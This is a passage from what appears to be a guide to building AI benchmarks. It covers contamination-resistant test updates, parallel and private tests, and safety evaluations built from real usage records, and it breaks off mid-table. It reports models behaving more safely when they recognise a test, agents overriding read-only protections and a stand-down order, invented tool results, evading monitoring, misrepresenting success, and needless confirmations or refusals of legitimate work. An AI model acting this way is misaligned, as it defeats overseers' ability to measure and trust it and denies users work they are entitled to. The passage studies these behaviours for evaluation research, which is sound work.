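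2. Choose five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K, and RepliQA (questions about invented people and events).
3. Have GPT-4o update the benchmarks in 20 ways. Sixteen of these reword, translate or rearrange the original question, and four generate a new question from it.
4. Train each model on each original benchmark. For mild contamination, mix the test items with 20,000 ordinary training examples. For intensive contamination, use the test items alone.
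5. Record which questions each model gets right on the original and updated versions.

Both recipes show the model every test item three times, so "mild" refers to dilution and not to fewer exposures.

Earlier studies usually judged a new version of a test by average accuracy. Some counted it as a success if a contaminated model scored lower on the new version, others if its score matched that of a clean model on the old one. Sun and colleagues object that a drop is hard to interpret without the clean model's score for comparison, and that two averages can match even if the model gets different questions right. They therefore compare results question by question.

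Let *M* be the clean model, *M\** the same model after contamination, *D* the original test and *D′* the updated one. *R*(*M*, *D*) is a list with a 1 for each question that *M* gets right on *D* and a 0 for each one it gets wrong. *H* is the share of questions on which two such lists differ. Then

fidelity = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*), *R*(*M*, *D′*))

contamination resistance = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D′*), *R*(*M\**, *D′*)).

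Here is a case with ten questions:

| Model and version | Results on questions 1–10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, original | 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 60% |
| Clean, updated | 1 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 60% |
| Contaminated, updated | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 80% |
| Contaminated, original | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 90% |

The first two rows differ on questions 6 and 7, so fidelity is 0.8 even though the averages are equal. The second and third rows differ on questions 6 and 8, so resistance is also 0.8. Without an update, fidelity is 1 by definition, and resistance is 0.7 because the first and last rows differ on three questions. The update has therefore removed a third of the effect of contamination, reducing the number of differing questions from three to two.

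An update needs to do well on both measures. Replacing GSM8K with a history exam would score high on resistance, because memorised arithmetic answers don't help with history, but the exam would not test arithmetic.

### Results for the 20 updates

The table gives averages over the ten models on MMLU.

| Update | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
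| Typos | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Shuffled answer options | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| Generated questions in the same style | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| Generated analysis questions | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| Generated recall questions | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

MPA combines several rewrites. It adds a background scenario, changes the question's syntax and vocabulary, paraphrases and shuffles the answer options, and adds a wrong one. Under mild contamination, training changed 11.8% of answers without MPA and 9.9% with it. But MPA also changed the clean model's result on 31.4% of the questions.

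Small edits and translation into Chinese barely improved resistance on MMLU, so most of what the models had gained from training evidently didn't depend on the exact wording. But on RepliQA, translation into Chinese raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966 under mild contamination, apparently because facts the models had learned in English about invented people didn't help them answer in Chinese. Both kinds of contaminated model in the opening example therefore seem to occur, and a builder can't tell in advance which kind a benchmark will produce.

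None of the 16 methods that keep the original question had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged test on every benchmark. MPA, one of the best, had a resistance of 0.921 on ARC-Challenge under mild contamination, compared with 0.923 for the unchanged test. Sun and colleagues tried the four methods that generate new questions only on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. These methods had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged test on both benchmarks, but their fidelity was low.

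The tests agree even less than those fidelity scores suggest, because two unrelated tests would agree on many questions by chance. If a model scores 70% on each, it will get both questions in a pair right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, which gives a fidelity of 0.58. Correlation avoids this problem because it is zero for unrelated tests. Sun and colleagues suggest it for benchmarks with graded scores, but it also works for right and wrong answers. In the ten-question case, the correlation between the first two rows is 0.58, compared with a fidelity of 0.8.

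Generated questions may also have high resistance simply because they are easy. Suppose a clean model scores 67% on the original questions and 97% on the generated ones. Contamination can then correct at most 3% of its answers to the generated questions, and fidelity would be about 0.66 even if the two sets of results were unrelated. These figures are very close to those for recall questions. Reporting the clean model's accuracy on the updated test would show whether this is the reason.

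On RepliQA, by contrast, most updates had a fidelity above 0.95, but the clean models could answer very few of the questions. Yi-1.5-34B's accuracy rose by 92.9 points after intensive contamination, so it was at most 7.1% before. A model that fails nearly every question in both versions of the test has high fidelity whatever the update does.

Resistance is also affected by side effects of training. On the unchanged GSM8K questions, mild contamination changed 25.2% of results but raised accuracy by an average of only 11.5 points, so about 18 answers in 100 went from wrong to right and 7 went from right to wrong. Forgetting probably accounts for most of the losses. A useful control would be to train a copy of each model on the same amount of unrelated text and count how many of its answers change.

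### Bad rewrites and fragile models

When the update is a rewording, 1 minus fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *ReCode* and *FLUKE* use the same quantity to measure a lack of robustness. This makes fidelity hard to interpret in robustness benchmarks, because it falls in the same way whether a valid rewording exposes a weakness in the clean model or the rewording is faulty.

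In one faulty rewording from the study by Sun and colleagues, MPA took the TruthfulQA question "At what age can you vote?", added background about democracy, and asked for the minimum voting age in the United States, which made the original answer incorrect.

Suppose the clean model's result changes on 100 of 1,000 reworded questions, giving a fidelity of 0.90. People then answer the reworded questions without seeing the old labels. If they find that 60 of the 100 rewordings changed the correct answer and all the others are sound, the builder drops those 60, and the flip rate on the remaining 940 questions is 4.3%. If they find no faults, the flip rate is 10%, all of it due to a weakness of the model. Both cases have the same fidelity score, so the label check described for reworded questions is essential here too.

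Sun and colleagues recommend manually checking updates with low fidelity, but updates with high fidelity can also have wrong labels. For example, the careless paraphrase of the returns policy would raise the fidelity of a model that answers "no" to everything, because "no" matches the old label on both versions.

Choosing updates for their high fidelity would also defeat the purpose of a robustness benchmark, because it favours rewordings that models already handle. Fidelity makes more sense for an ordinary benchmark whose owner wants scores on the old and new versions to mean the same thing.

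Like a flip rate, fidelity also picks up chance. If a model solved a fifth of the questions half the time and its results on the rest were stable, an unchanged test would have a fidelity of only 0.90 when compared with itself. (This doesn't affect the multiple-choice results above, because the option with the highest probability counted as the model's answer.)

In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that accounts for chance. They study methods that suppress memorised answers while a model is writing, but the measure would also suit updated tests. It samples many responses to each question to estimate the probability of a correct one, then averages the differences between two models across questions. It also groups questions by how often the clean model solves them and gives each group equal weight, because questions that the clean model never solves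 can otherwise dominate the result. For Llama 2, these made up nearly a quarter of GSM8K, and a method that made the contaminated model fail every question would score perfectly on them. The same grouping would correct the inflated fidelity on RepliQA.

### Newly written parallel tests

Another remedy is to write new questions in the style of the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, which introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K. GSM1k's writers invented new problems, whereas templates like those in *GSM-Symbolic* put new numbers into existing ones.

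Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a given number of steps, without help from a language model. A trusted annotator reviewed each draft, and another person solved it without seeing the answer. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this solving check and 1,375 passed a final audit. The team then discarded 170 more so that answer sizes matched those in GSM8K.

They checked the match in three ways:

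- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are unlikely to have seen GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

These checks are reassuring, but with only 14 people, the second one could easily miss a 10% difference in difficulty.

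Models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no gap. Given the size of the two sets, a difference of about three points could be chance for a model that scores around 80%.

Memorisation explains only part of the gap. Models that gave the text of GSM8K a higher probability, a sign that they had been trained on it, tended to have larger gaps, but there were clear exceptions. Of all the models, the base version of Mixtral 8x22B gave GSM8K the lowest probability and the instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, yet their gaps were similar. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had collected training data similar to GSM8K, or had chosen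 between versions of a model by their scores on it. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that an imperfect match between the two sets could equally cause a gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reads the results as a sign of exposure in this study, and points out that they can't guarantee that no model had been trained on GSM1k.

The lack of a gap between scores on old and new questions also does not rule out training on the old ones. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the unseen half. Training on semantic duplicates of the puzzles had a similar effect. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimate for real training data, accuracy on unseen puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related set of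 detective puzzles stayed flat, but Olmo 3 was close to chance on those and had little room to show a change.

The effect was weaker on other benchmarks. Training on half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, raised accuracy by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 on the other. In both cases, though, the model had learned something about this kind of puzzle that also worked on new examples, and this would also raise its score on a parallel test written to resemble the original. Such a test can reveal that a model has memorised particular answers, but not whether its skill extends beyond that style of question.

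A parallel test does not measure robustness by itself. Its questions are not paired with questions in the old test, so a builder can calculate the difference between the two average scores but not a flip rate. To measure robustness, the builder also has to reword the new questions.

### Invented documents

Writers can invent the facts for tests that have a model read a document. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) hired a company whose writers produced 17,954 articles of about 1,000 words on imaginary people, places and events. Other workers wrote five questions for each article from an automatic summary. About a fifth of the questions can't be answered from the article, and the model should say so.

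All 18 models in the study did better on TriviaQA, an older set of questions with real Wikipedia pages, than on RepliQA. One model, Command R+, found only half as much of the correct answer text on RepliQA. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that models rely more on memory than on the document provided, though part of the gap may come from differences between the two sets' articles and questions. They tested this more directly by removing the documents. On TriviaQA, the models tested this way did about as well without the page as with it, so a high score there is poor evidence that a model read the page.

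A builder can run the same check on any benchmark with documents. For the returns policy, the builder would give the model the customer's question about a sale jacket without the policy. If the model answers "no", it may be relying on what shops usually do. Inventing a shop with a 30-day return period and no returns on sale items therefore only partly protects the test, because the model can guess those rules. The model would have to read the policy if the period were 23 days or if the shop accepted returns only on sale items.

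Models can memorise invented facts once they are public. RepliQA had the lowest resistance of the five benchmarks in the study by Sun and colleagues. Without an update, it scored 0.709 under mild contamination and 0.597 under intensive contamination. Monteiro and colleagues had planned for memorisation by dividing RepliQA's articles into five parts and scheduling their release between June 2024 and June 2025. They advised testers to use the latest part, or to compare it with the first. The release schedule has now ended, so a new model may have seen any of the five parts.

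The division is worth copying. A random draw within each topic assigned nearly every article to a part, so the parts should be about equally difficult. Zhang and colleagues had to work hard to match GSM1k to a test others had written years earlier, and doubts about the match remain. A builder who writes 2,000 items, publishes a random half and keeps the rest private gets a matched pair of tests without that work.

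### Private and refreshed tests

Keeping a test private protects it only partly. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that developers would train on them, but held back some extra problems in case they did. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so new models may have seen it. Privacy also makes faults harder to find, because outsiders can't inspect the tasks the way they could with SWE-bench Verified.

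*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examines whether private tests stay useful for longer than public ones. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score near the highest score yet reached, and so close together that the differences could be noise. By its index, 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. It finds no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concludes that hiding test data doesn't prevent saturation.

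That conclusion is too strong, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, the true share among private benchmarks could be from about 7% to 93%. Saturation is also different from memorisation. Models may reach the top of a private test because they have become good at the task, and a leaked test may still separate models that memorised different amounts of it. The result is a good reason not to expect a private test to stay difficult, but it doesn't show that keeping a test private fails to prevent memorised answers.

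Akhtar and colleagues also recommend refreshing benchmarks and rotating hidden subsets, but their data offer limited support for this. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. The deliberate contamination experiments are a better argument for refreshing, since they show how much a model can gain from a test it has seen.

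In a robustness benchmark, a refresh has to replace whole groups of items. If the seed items stay public and only the rewordings are new, a contaminated model may still recall the answers. The builder should therefore keep each new seed item private along with all its variants and publish them together when they retire. Comparing private groups with public ones then separates memory from robustness. For the contaminated model that recalls answers in any wording, the results would be:

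| Questions | Original wording | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 90% | 87% | 3 points |
| Private | 60% | 48% | 12 points |

The 30-point gap between public and private questions in their original wording shows the effect of contamination, and the 12-point drop on the private questions is the model's real sensitivity to rewording. For the model that recalls answers only when the questions keep their original wording, the drop on public questions would be 42 points, but the private row would stay the same. As with private templates, the two groups must be equally difficult, and both must have sound labels.

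## Building safety tests from records of real use

Keeping test items private stops a model from recalling the answers, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. This matters most for safety tests, which measure a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge. Suppose the shop's assistant can issue refunds, but only a manager may approve exceptions to the returns policy. A test builder invents a scenario in which a customer begs for a refund on her sale jacket, the manager is on a flight, and a note mentions that nobody audits refunds. The assistant should refuse, but if it infers from these convenient details that the scenario is a test, it may refuse there and still grant a real customer the same refund.

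Anthropic describes the same risk in its notes on an update to Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and acts it out with the model under test. A model that spots the test may act more cautiously than in real use, and the results could therefore overestimate its safety. In the terms of a robustness claim, the modifier is whether a situation looks like a test, and the target is the model's behaviour, which should stay the same either way.

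Builders can make tests harder to recognise by using records of real use. Four methods differ in how much of the record they keep:

| Method | Kept from the record | Written by models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing invented scenarios with real sessions | nothing, because the real sessions serve only as a comparison | the whole scenario |
| Recreating a task | the user's first message | everything after it |
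| Continuing a session | every turn up to a chosen point | later messages, tool results and responses |
| Replaying a conversation | every turn up to one of the user's messages | the next response |

### Three measures of evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. The ability and the tendency need separate measures.

**Detection when asked** measures a model's ability to recognize tests. The tester shows the model a transcript and asks whether it comes from a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using a separate copy of the model to classify each transcript.

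**Unprompted mentions** measure how often the target model says, without being asked, that it is being tested. A monitoring model reads the target's reasoning and flags these statements. Williams and colleagues also counted "metagaming", or reasoning about how others oversee the model's work.

| Measure on GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | Handcrafted alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | at least 98.9% |
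| States that it is in a test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% |
| Reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 61.87–76.03% |

The alignment tests look for behaviour such as scheming or cheating at a task. The two unprompted signals were about 70 to 1,500 times as common in these tests as in real conversations. Models also take some real conversations for tests, as the 5.38% in the first row shows. These mostly seemed to be users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

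In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat unprompted mentions as a lower bound on a model's awareness of being tested, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Detection when asked is probably closer to an upper bound, since the question raises a possibility the model might never have considered.

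**Realism win rate** compares test transcripts with real ones. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, show a judge model one of each and have it rank them by realism. Then

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge ranks the test transcript as more realistic / all pairs.

If the judge prefers the test transcript in 5 of 25 pairs, the rate is 20%. A rate of 50% means the judge does no better than guessing. Kissane and colleagues prefer this measure to ratings of single transcripts because their judge gave extreme ratings and sometimes confidently labelled real sessions as tests.

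The score depends heavily on the real transcripts in the comparison. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, it tended to mistake the harmful ones for tests. A test about harm can therefore score low even if every detail is realistic. Real transcripts with similar content, scored the same way, give a fairer baseline than 50%. Ahlqvist and colleagues found some circular rankings (A looks more real than B, B than C, and C than A), so small differences in score don't mean much.

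Kissane and colleagues used the measure to test whether real materials make Petri's scenarios more convincing. They gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions for a model), tool definitions and code. On coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, this raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly, so more realism doesn't necessarily change the result. But the tests were still fairly easy to spot at a win rate of 32.8%, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain it is being tested.

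The same materials hardly helped with a scenario in which the model could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near 0% until the researchers rewrote the scenario, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the materials to the rewritten scenario raised it to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a forum post, reports similarly small gains for chat scenarios. Individual messages became harder to tell from real ones, but the plot and harmful subject still made the conversation as a whole easy to distinguish from a real one.

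### Invented scenarios beside real sessions

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate two sources of suspicion. Awareness is *task-driven* if it comes from the work that the scenario involves, and *environment-driven* if it comes from details such as an implausible user or tool result. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and were testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They went through five steps:

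1. Log the institute's own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.
2. Have a model summarise the task in each session.
3. Have an evaluator model act out those ordinary tasks in a set-up that imitates Claude Code, playing the user and writing the tool results.
4. Run invented scenarios with opportunities for sabotage in the same set-up.
5. Show models pairs of transcripts and ask which one comes from a test.

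Steps 2 and 3 provide a control. The simulated ordinary tasks involve the same work as the real sessions, so judges should be able to tell them apart only by the environment. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, identified the simulation 62% of the time, and most of the others did worse than chance. The 62% may be inflated, because all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5 while each judge's simulated sessions were its own. Opus 4.5 may have noticed the difference between the two models.

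The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, and they often gave the scenarios' high stakes as the reason. Souly and colleagues argue that awareness prompted by the task itself may be unavoidable, and that it does little harm if the same tasks occur in real use, because they would raise the same suspicion there. This is reasonable for tasks that do occur, but we can't use the records to confirm it for situations that no deployed model has faced.

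Across all the scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but Souly and colleagues couldn't read its reasoning, so its result isn't comparable with the others.

The institute's researchers found no sabotage by any model, but they did not measure whether this held in later use. The only evidence about real use is anecdotal and concerns refusals. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help in the scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice when the researchers asked for help with their own work. A lack of sabotage is harder to confirm than refusals, because a model that sabotages work only when confident it will not be caught would also have passed.

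### Recreating a task from its first message

Ahlqvist and colleagues adapted the institute's control. They started from the user's real first message and compared each recreated session with its original. Research fellows donated 50 Claude Code sessions, and for each one the researchers went through four steps:

1. Turn the first message into an instruction for an auditor model.
2. Have the auditor act out the session with the target and write the tool results.
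3. Cut both transcripts before the second user message, so that each contains one request and the work that followed.
4. Have a copy of the target judge which transcript is more realistic, once in each order.

They also tried two ways to make the recreation more realistic. In the first, a copy of the target criticised the auditor's drafts and the auditor revised them. This raised the win rate by 11 to 26 points on the four models. In the second, the target ran inside real coding software, such as Claude Code. This raised the rate by 6 to 16 points on three of the models. Even with the better method for each model, the rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Using both methods together did not reliably help.

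This result looks much worse than the institute's, where 62% accuracy corresponds to a win rate of 38%. Newer models may be better at spotting simulations. The comparison was also harder for a simulation to pass, because a judge that sees two versions of the same task can focus on small differences in the environment. The two studies therefore can't show how quickly models are improving at detection.

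The recreated tasks are routine work that gives the target no temptation to misbehave, so they test the environment rather than the target's safety. Ahlqvist and colleagues also applied the criticism method to 149 safety scenarios. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% on Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% on Opus 4.8. A score for concerning behaviour rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5.

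However, the scenarios themselves had become less blunt and slower to develop. In one original scenario, GPT-5.5 monitors a power station, finds that managers have under-reported its emissions, alerts the regulator and later overrides an order to stand down. In the more realistic version, emissions stay within the permitted limit, the plant manager is available, and nobody orders GPT-5.5 to stand down. Its better behaviour there doesn't show that it would act differently in the original situation. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also scored how closely each test followed its specification. For GPT-5.5, that score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains in realism persisted in the scenarios that stayed close to their specifications.

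### Continuing a real session

A builder can keep more of the record by letting a real session run to a chosen point and simulating only what follows. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, used this method to look for actions that go beyond what the user authorised:

1. Take sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of work with coding agents. Lim and Neo filtered 5,851 sessions down to 716, then drew 100 from 41 projects.
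2. Specify a situation, such as a file that the agent needs to edit but finds is read-only.
3. Have a model choose a point where the situation could arise naturally, and discard everything after it.
4. Have an auditor model continue as the user and supply the tool results, for up to three exchanges with the target.
5. Have judge models read the whole transcript but score only the continuation.

Three situations and three target models brought the total to 900 audits. Lim and Neo compared 90 of them with a separate set of 30 real sessions. Those 90 audits had a realism win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the ten real sessions they continued and 0.29 for scenarios invented from scratch. In the full 900, no target stated that it was in a test, but five audits contained an unclear sign that the target suspected it. One of the 100 real sessions also contained such a sign.

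The match between 0.42 and 0.43 is weaker evidence than it seems, because every audit began with a real session. A judge could accept a transcript because of its real opening and miss an artificial ending. Showing the judge two continuations from the same point, one real and one simulated, would be a stricter test. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, may also have been easy to fool. It gave invented scenarios a win rate of 0.29, while Sonnet 4.5 gave ordinary Petri scenarios 0.046 in the study by Kissane and colleagues. However, the two studies used different tasks and real transcripts.

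The results on read-only files show how to fix an unclear label. The three models overrode the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, but an agent could reasonably have taken the error for a fault. Lim and Neo therefore reran the same sessions with a written project rule against changing read-only files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never overrode the protection in the rerun, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 sessions. The two runs work like a contrast set, since the added rule makes the expected behaviour clear. A builder could do the same for the shop's assistant by continuing each chat with and without the sentence "Only a manager may approve exceptions".

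Lim and Neo did not check their rates against later use, but their result for Kimi K3 is consistent with its developer's report that the model can be excessively proactive.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, keep everything except the last response. Their method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
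2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and add them to the list of known ones.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, and use the share of responses it flags as a forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The shop could replay last month's chats with a new assistant and count how often it tried to issue a refund without approval.

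On all three awareness measures, GPT-5.2's rates in simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real conversations. That comparison replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations, but before a release the earlier turns come from an older model, and the new model might detect that it didn't write them. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is a useful check because it used conversations with GPT-5.2. The predicted rate at which GPT-5.4 would state that it was in a test was 2.7 per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 2.2.

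This is the only one of the four methods that researchers have checked systematically against later behaviour. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses. Williams and colleagues improved the method and revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the real results.

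| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presents invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Pretends to search while using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. For disallowed content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, and simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12. OpenAI's existing test, which used real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, got seven right. Three of its six misses were for extremist content, where it recorded no failures for any model and so could not show a change.

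Forecasts and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easier to achieve when some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others. A harder test is to compare simulation with the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate than this assumption on 11 of 20 behaviours and was no better overall. It was more accurate on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the other nine. The method therefore seems most useful for warning of large changes, when developers most need a forecast.

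The largest error was in the last row of the table, where the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also found that searching the simulated responses would have revealed the calculator behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common.

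### Consent and access

People who ask an assistant about a refund or their health don't expect their messages to become test items. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details automatically and published only aggregate figures. They also excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic and conversations with attachments, so their forecasts may not hold for any of these.

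Consent can also limit who can repeat a test. The fellows who gave their sessions to Ahlqvist and colleagues agreed only to internal use, so other researchers can't rerun the comparison on the same tasks.

Most outsiders have no access to private records. To test how well public ones work instead, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations, and correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. These forecasts are rough, but better than nothing. Public records also carry a risk of contamination.

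### Rare failures

Ordinary conversations contain few serious failures. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them, and of misrepresenting success in a similar share. That is about 170 sessions for each behaviour, which is enough to study. GPT-5.4 produced extremist content only 4.6 times per 100,000 responses, so a builder would need to replay about 217,000 conversations to expect ten examples. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

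Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Lim and Neo instead give the model opportunities to misbehave, which produces many more failures for the same effort. But the resulting failure rates depend on how often the auditor creates these opportunities, so they don't estimate how often users would encounter the behaviour.

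### Simulated tools and model judges

An agent that can send emails or change files could do real damage during a test, so another model usually has to simulate the results of its actions. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. A judge saw the same opening followed by a real and a simulated ending, and at first mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Few researchers outside OpenAI could supply all of those materials. The team had also tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, strengthening the judge as they went, so a judge from outside that process would be a fairer check.

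Grading is also difficult. In the institute's study, a model flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but people who reviewed a subset of them found only false positives. Lim and Neo had a person check 30 audits without seeing the judges' verdicts. In two of the three situations, the person agreed with the verdicts in every case they could decide. In the third, where the user only asks questions and the agent should not edit anything, the person agreed with seven out of ten. The disputed edits changed only comments or documentation, which the written definition counts but the person did not.

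In a sample weighted to represent all the audits, the person agreed with only 55% of that judge's positive verdicts. By the judge's count, Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 such sessions, but the count might be nearer 17 under the person's looser definition. Lim and Neo kept the strict definition. Both are defensible, so readers need to know which one a reported figure uses.

Checking a forecast against later behaviour doesn't remove this problem. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so a grader that missed half the failures would halve both the forecast and the rate measured after release, and the forecast would still look accurate. To find out whether the rates are right, people have to read a sample of the responses, including some that the grader passed.

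## Costing, sizing and checking a benchmark

Whichever method a builder uses, people have to check the items, and checking often costs more than producing them. The builder therefore needs to plan the cost per item, the number of items and the acceptable share of faulty ones together, ideally before anyone writes a question.

### Cost per accepted item

A builder pays for every candidate item, including those that reviewers reject:

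cost per accepted item = (production cost + review cost) / acceptance rate

If each candidate question costs $6 to write and $4 to review, and reviewers accept 80% of candidates, each accepted question costs $12.50.

GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, cost about $120,000, or $268 per question, excluding the salary of the researcher who ran the project. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Each candidate question took roughly two hours of their time: 30 minutes to write, 15 minutes for each of two experts in the field to answer, and 20 minutes for each of three experts from other fields. A candidate cost about $50 to write and $150 to check, and an acceptance rate of about 75% would bring the cost to $268 per accepted question. Many testers use only the Diamond subset, which *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes as the 198 questions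 that both experts in the field answered correctly and most of the experts from other fields got wrong. If the full cost is spread over those 198 questions, each cost $606.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) set aside $500,000 in prizes for a benchmark with 2,500 public questions. The prizes went to only 550 questions, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. The other contributors were offered only co-authorship. The prizes average $200 per public question, but this excludes the cost of reviewing. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models would fail, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. Each question received one to three first-round reviews of three to five minutes. At $100 an hour, that round alone would have cost between $65,000 and $325,000.

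Questions that need no specialist knowledge are much cheaper. Writing *QuALITY* (2021), a set of questions about long passages, cost $2.10 per question. Writers earned an average of $17.54 per passage and platform fees added 20%, which works out to ten questions per passage. On average, only 4.2 of the ten earned a bonus, which required checkers to agree with the label, find the question clear and fail to answer it after a quick look at the passage. Writing therefore cost about $5 per bonus-earning question, excluding the checkers' pay.

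Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for human answers to their generated items, or about $1.40 per answer. This excludes the model calls and the work of the researcher who judged 1,347 outputs while developing the prompts.

The table applies the formula to each method. It rests on these assumptions:

- An answer from a crowdworker costs $1.40. Hand-written questions get five answers and have a 15% rejection rate, as in CondaQA. Generated and reworded questions get three.
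- The acceptance rate for generated questions comes from the CondaQA sample that Gill and colleagues produced. The two rates for reworded questions are the highest and lowest pass rates in *FLUKE*.
- A template takes an hour to write at $100, and people check ten of its instances.
- Three people spend ten minutes each on a rewritten document, at the $16 an hour that Gill and colleagues paid researchers. The 60% acceptance rate matches the earlier example of documents with ten mentions of a fact.
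- One person spends 15 minutes on each real session, also at $16 an hour, and 12% of sessions are usable, which is the share that Lim and Neo kept.

The model costs and the template acceptance rate are guesses.

| Method | Production | Review | Accepted | Cost per accepted item |
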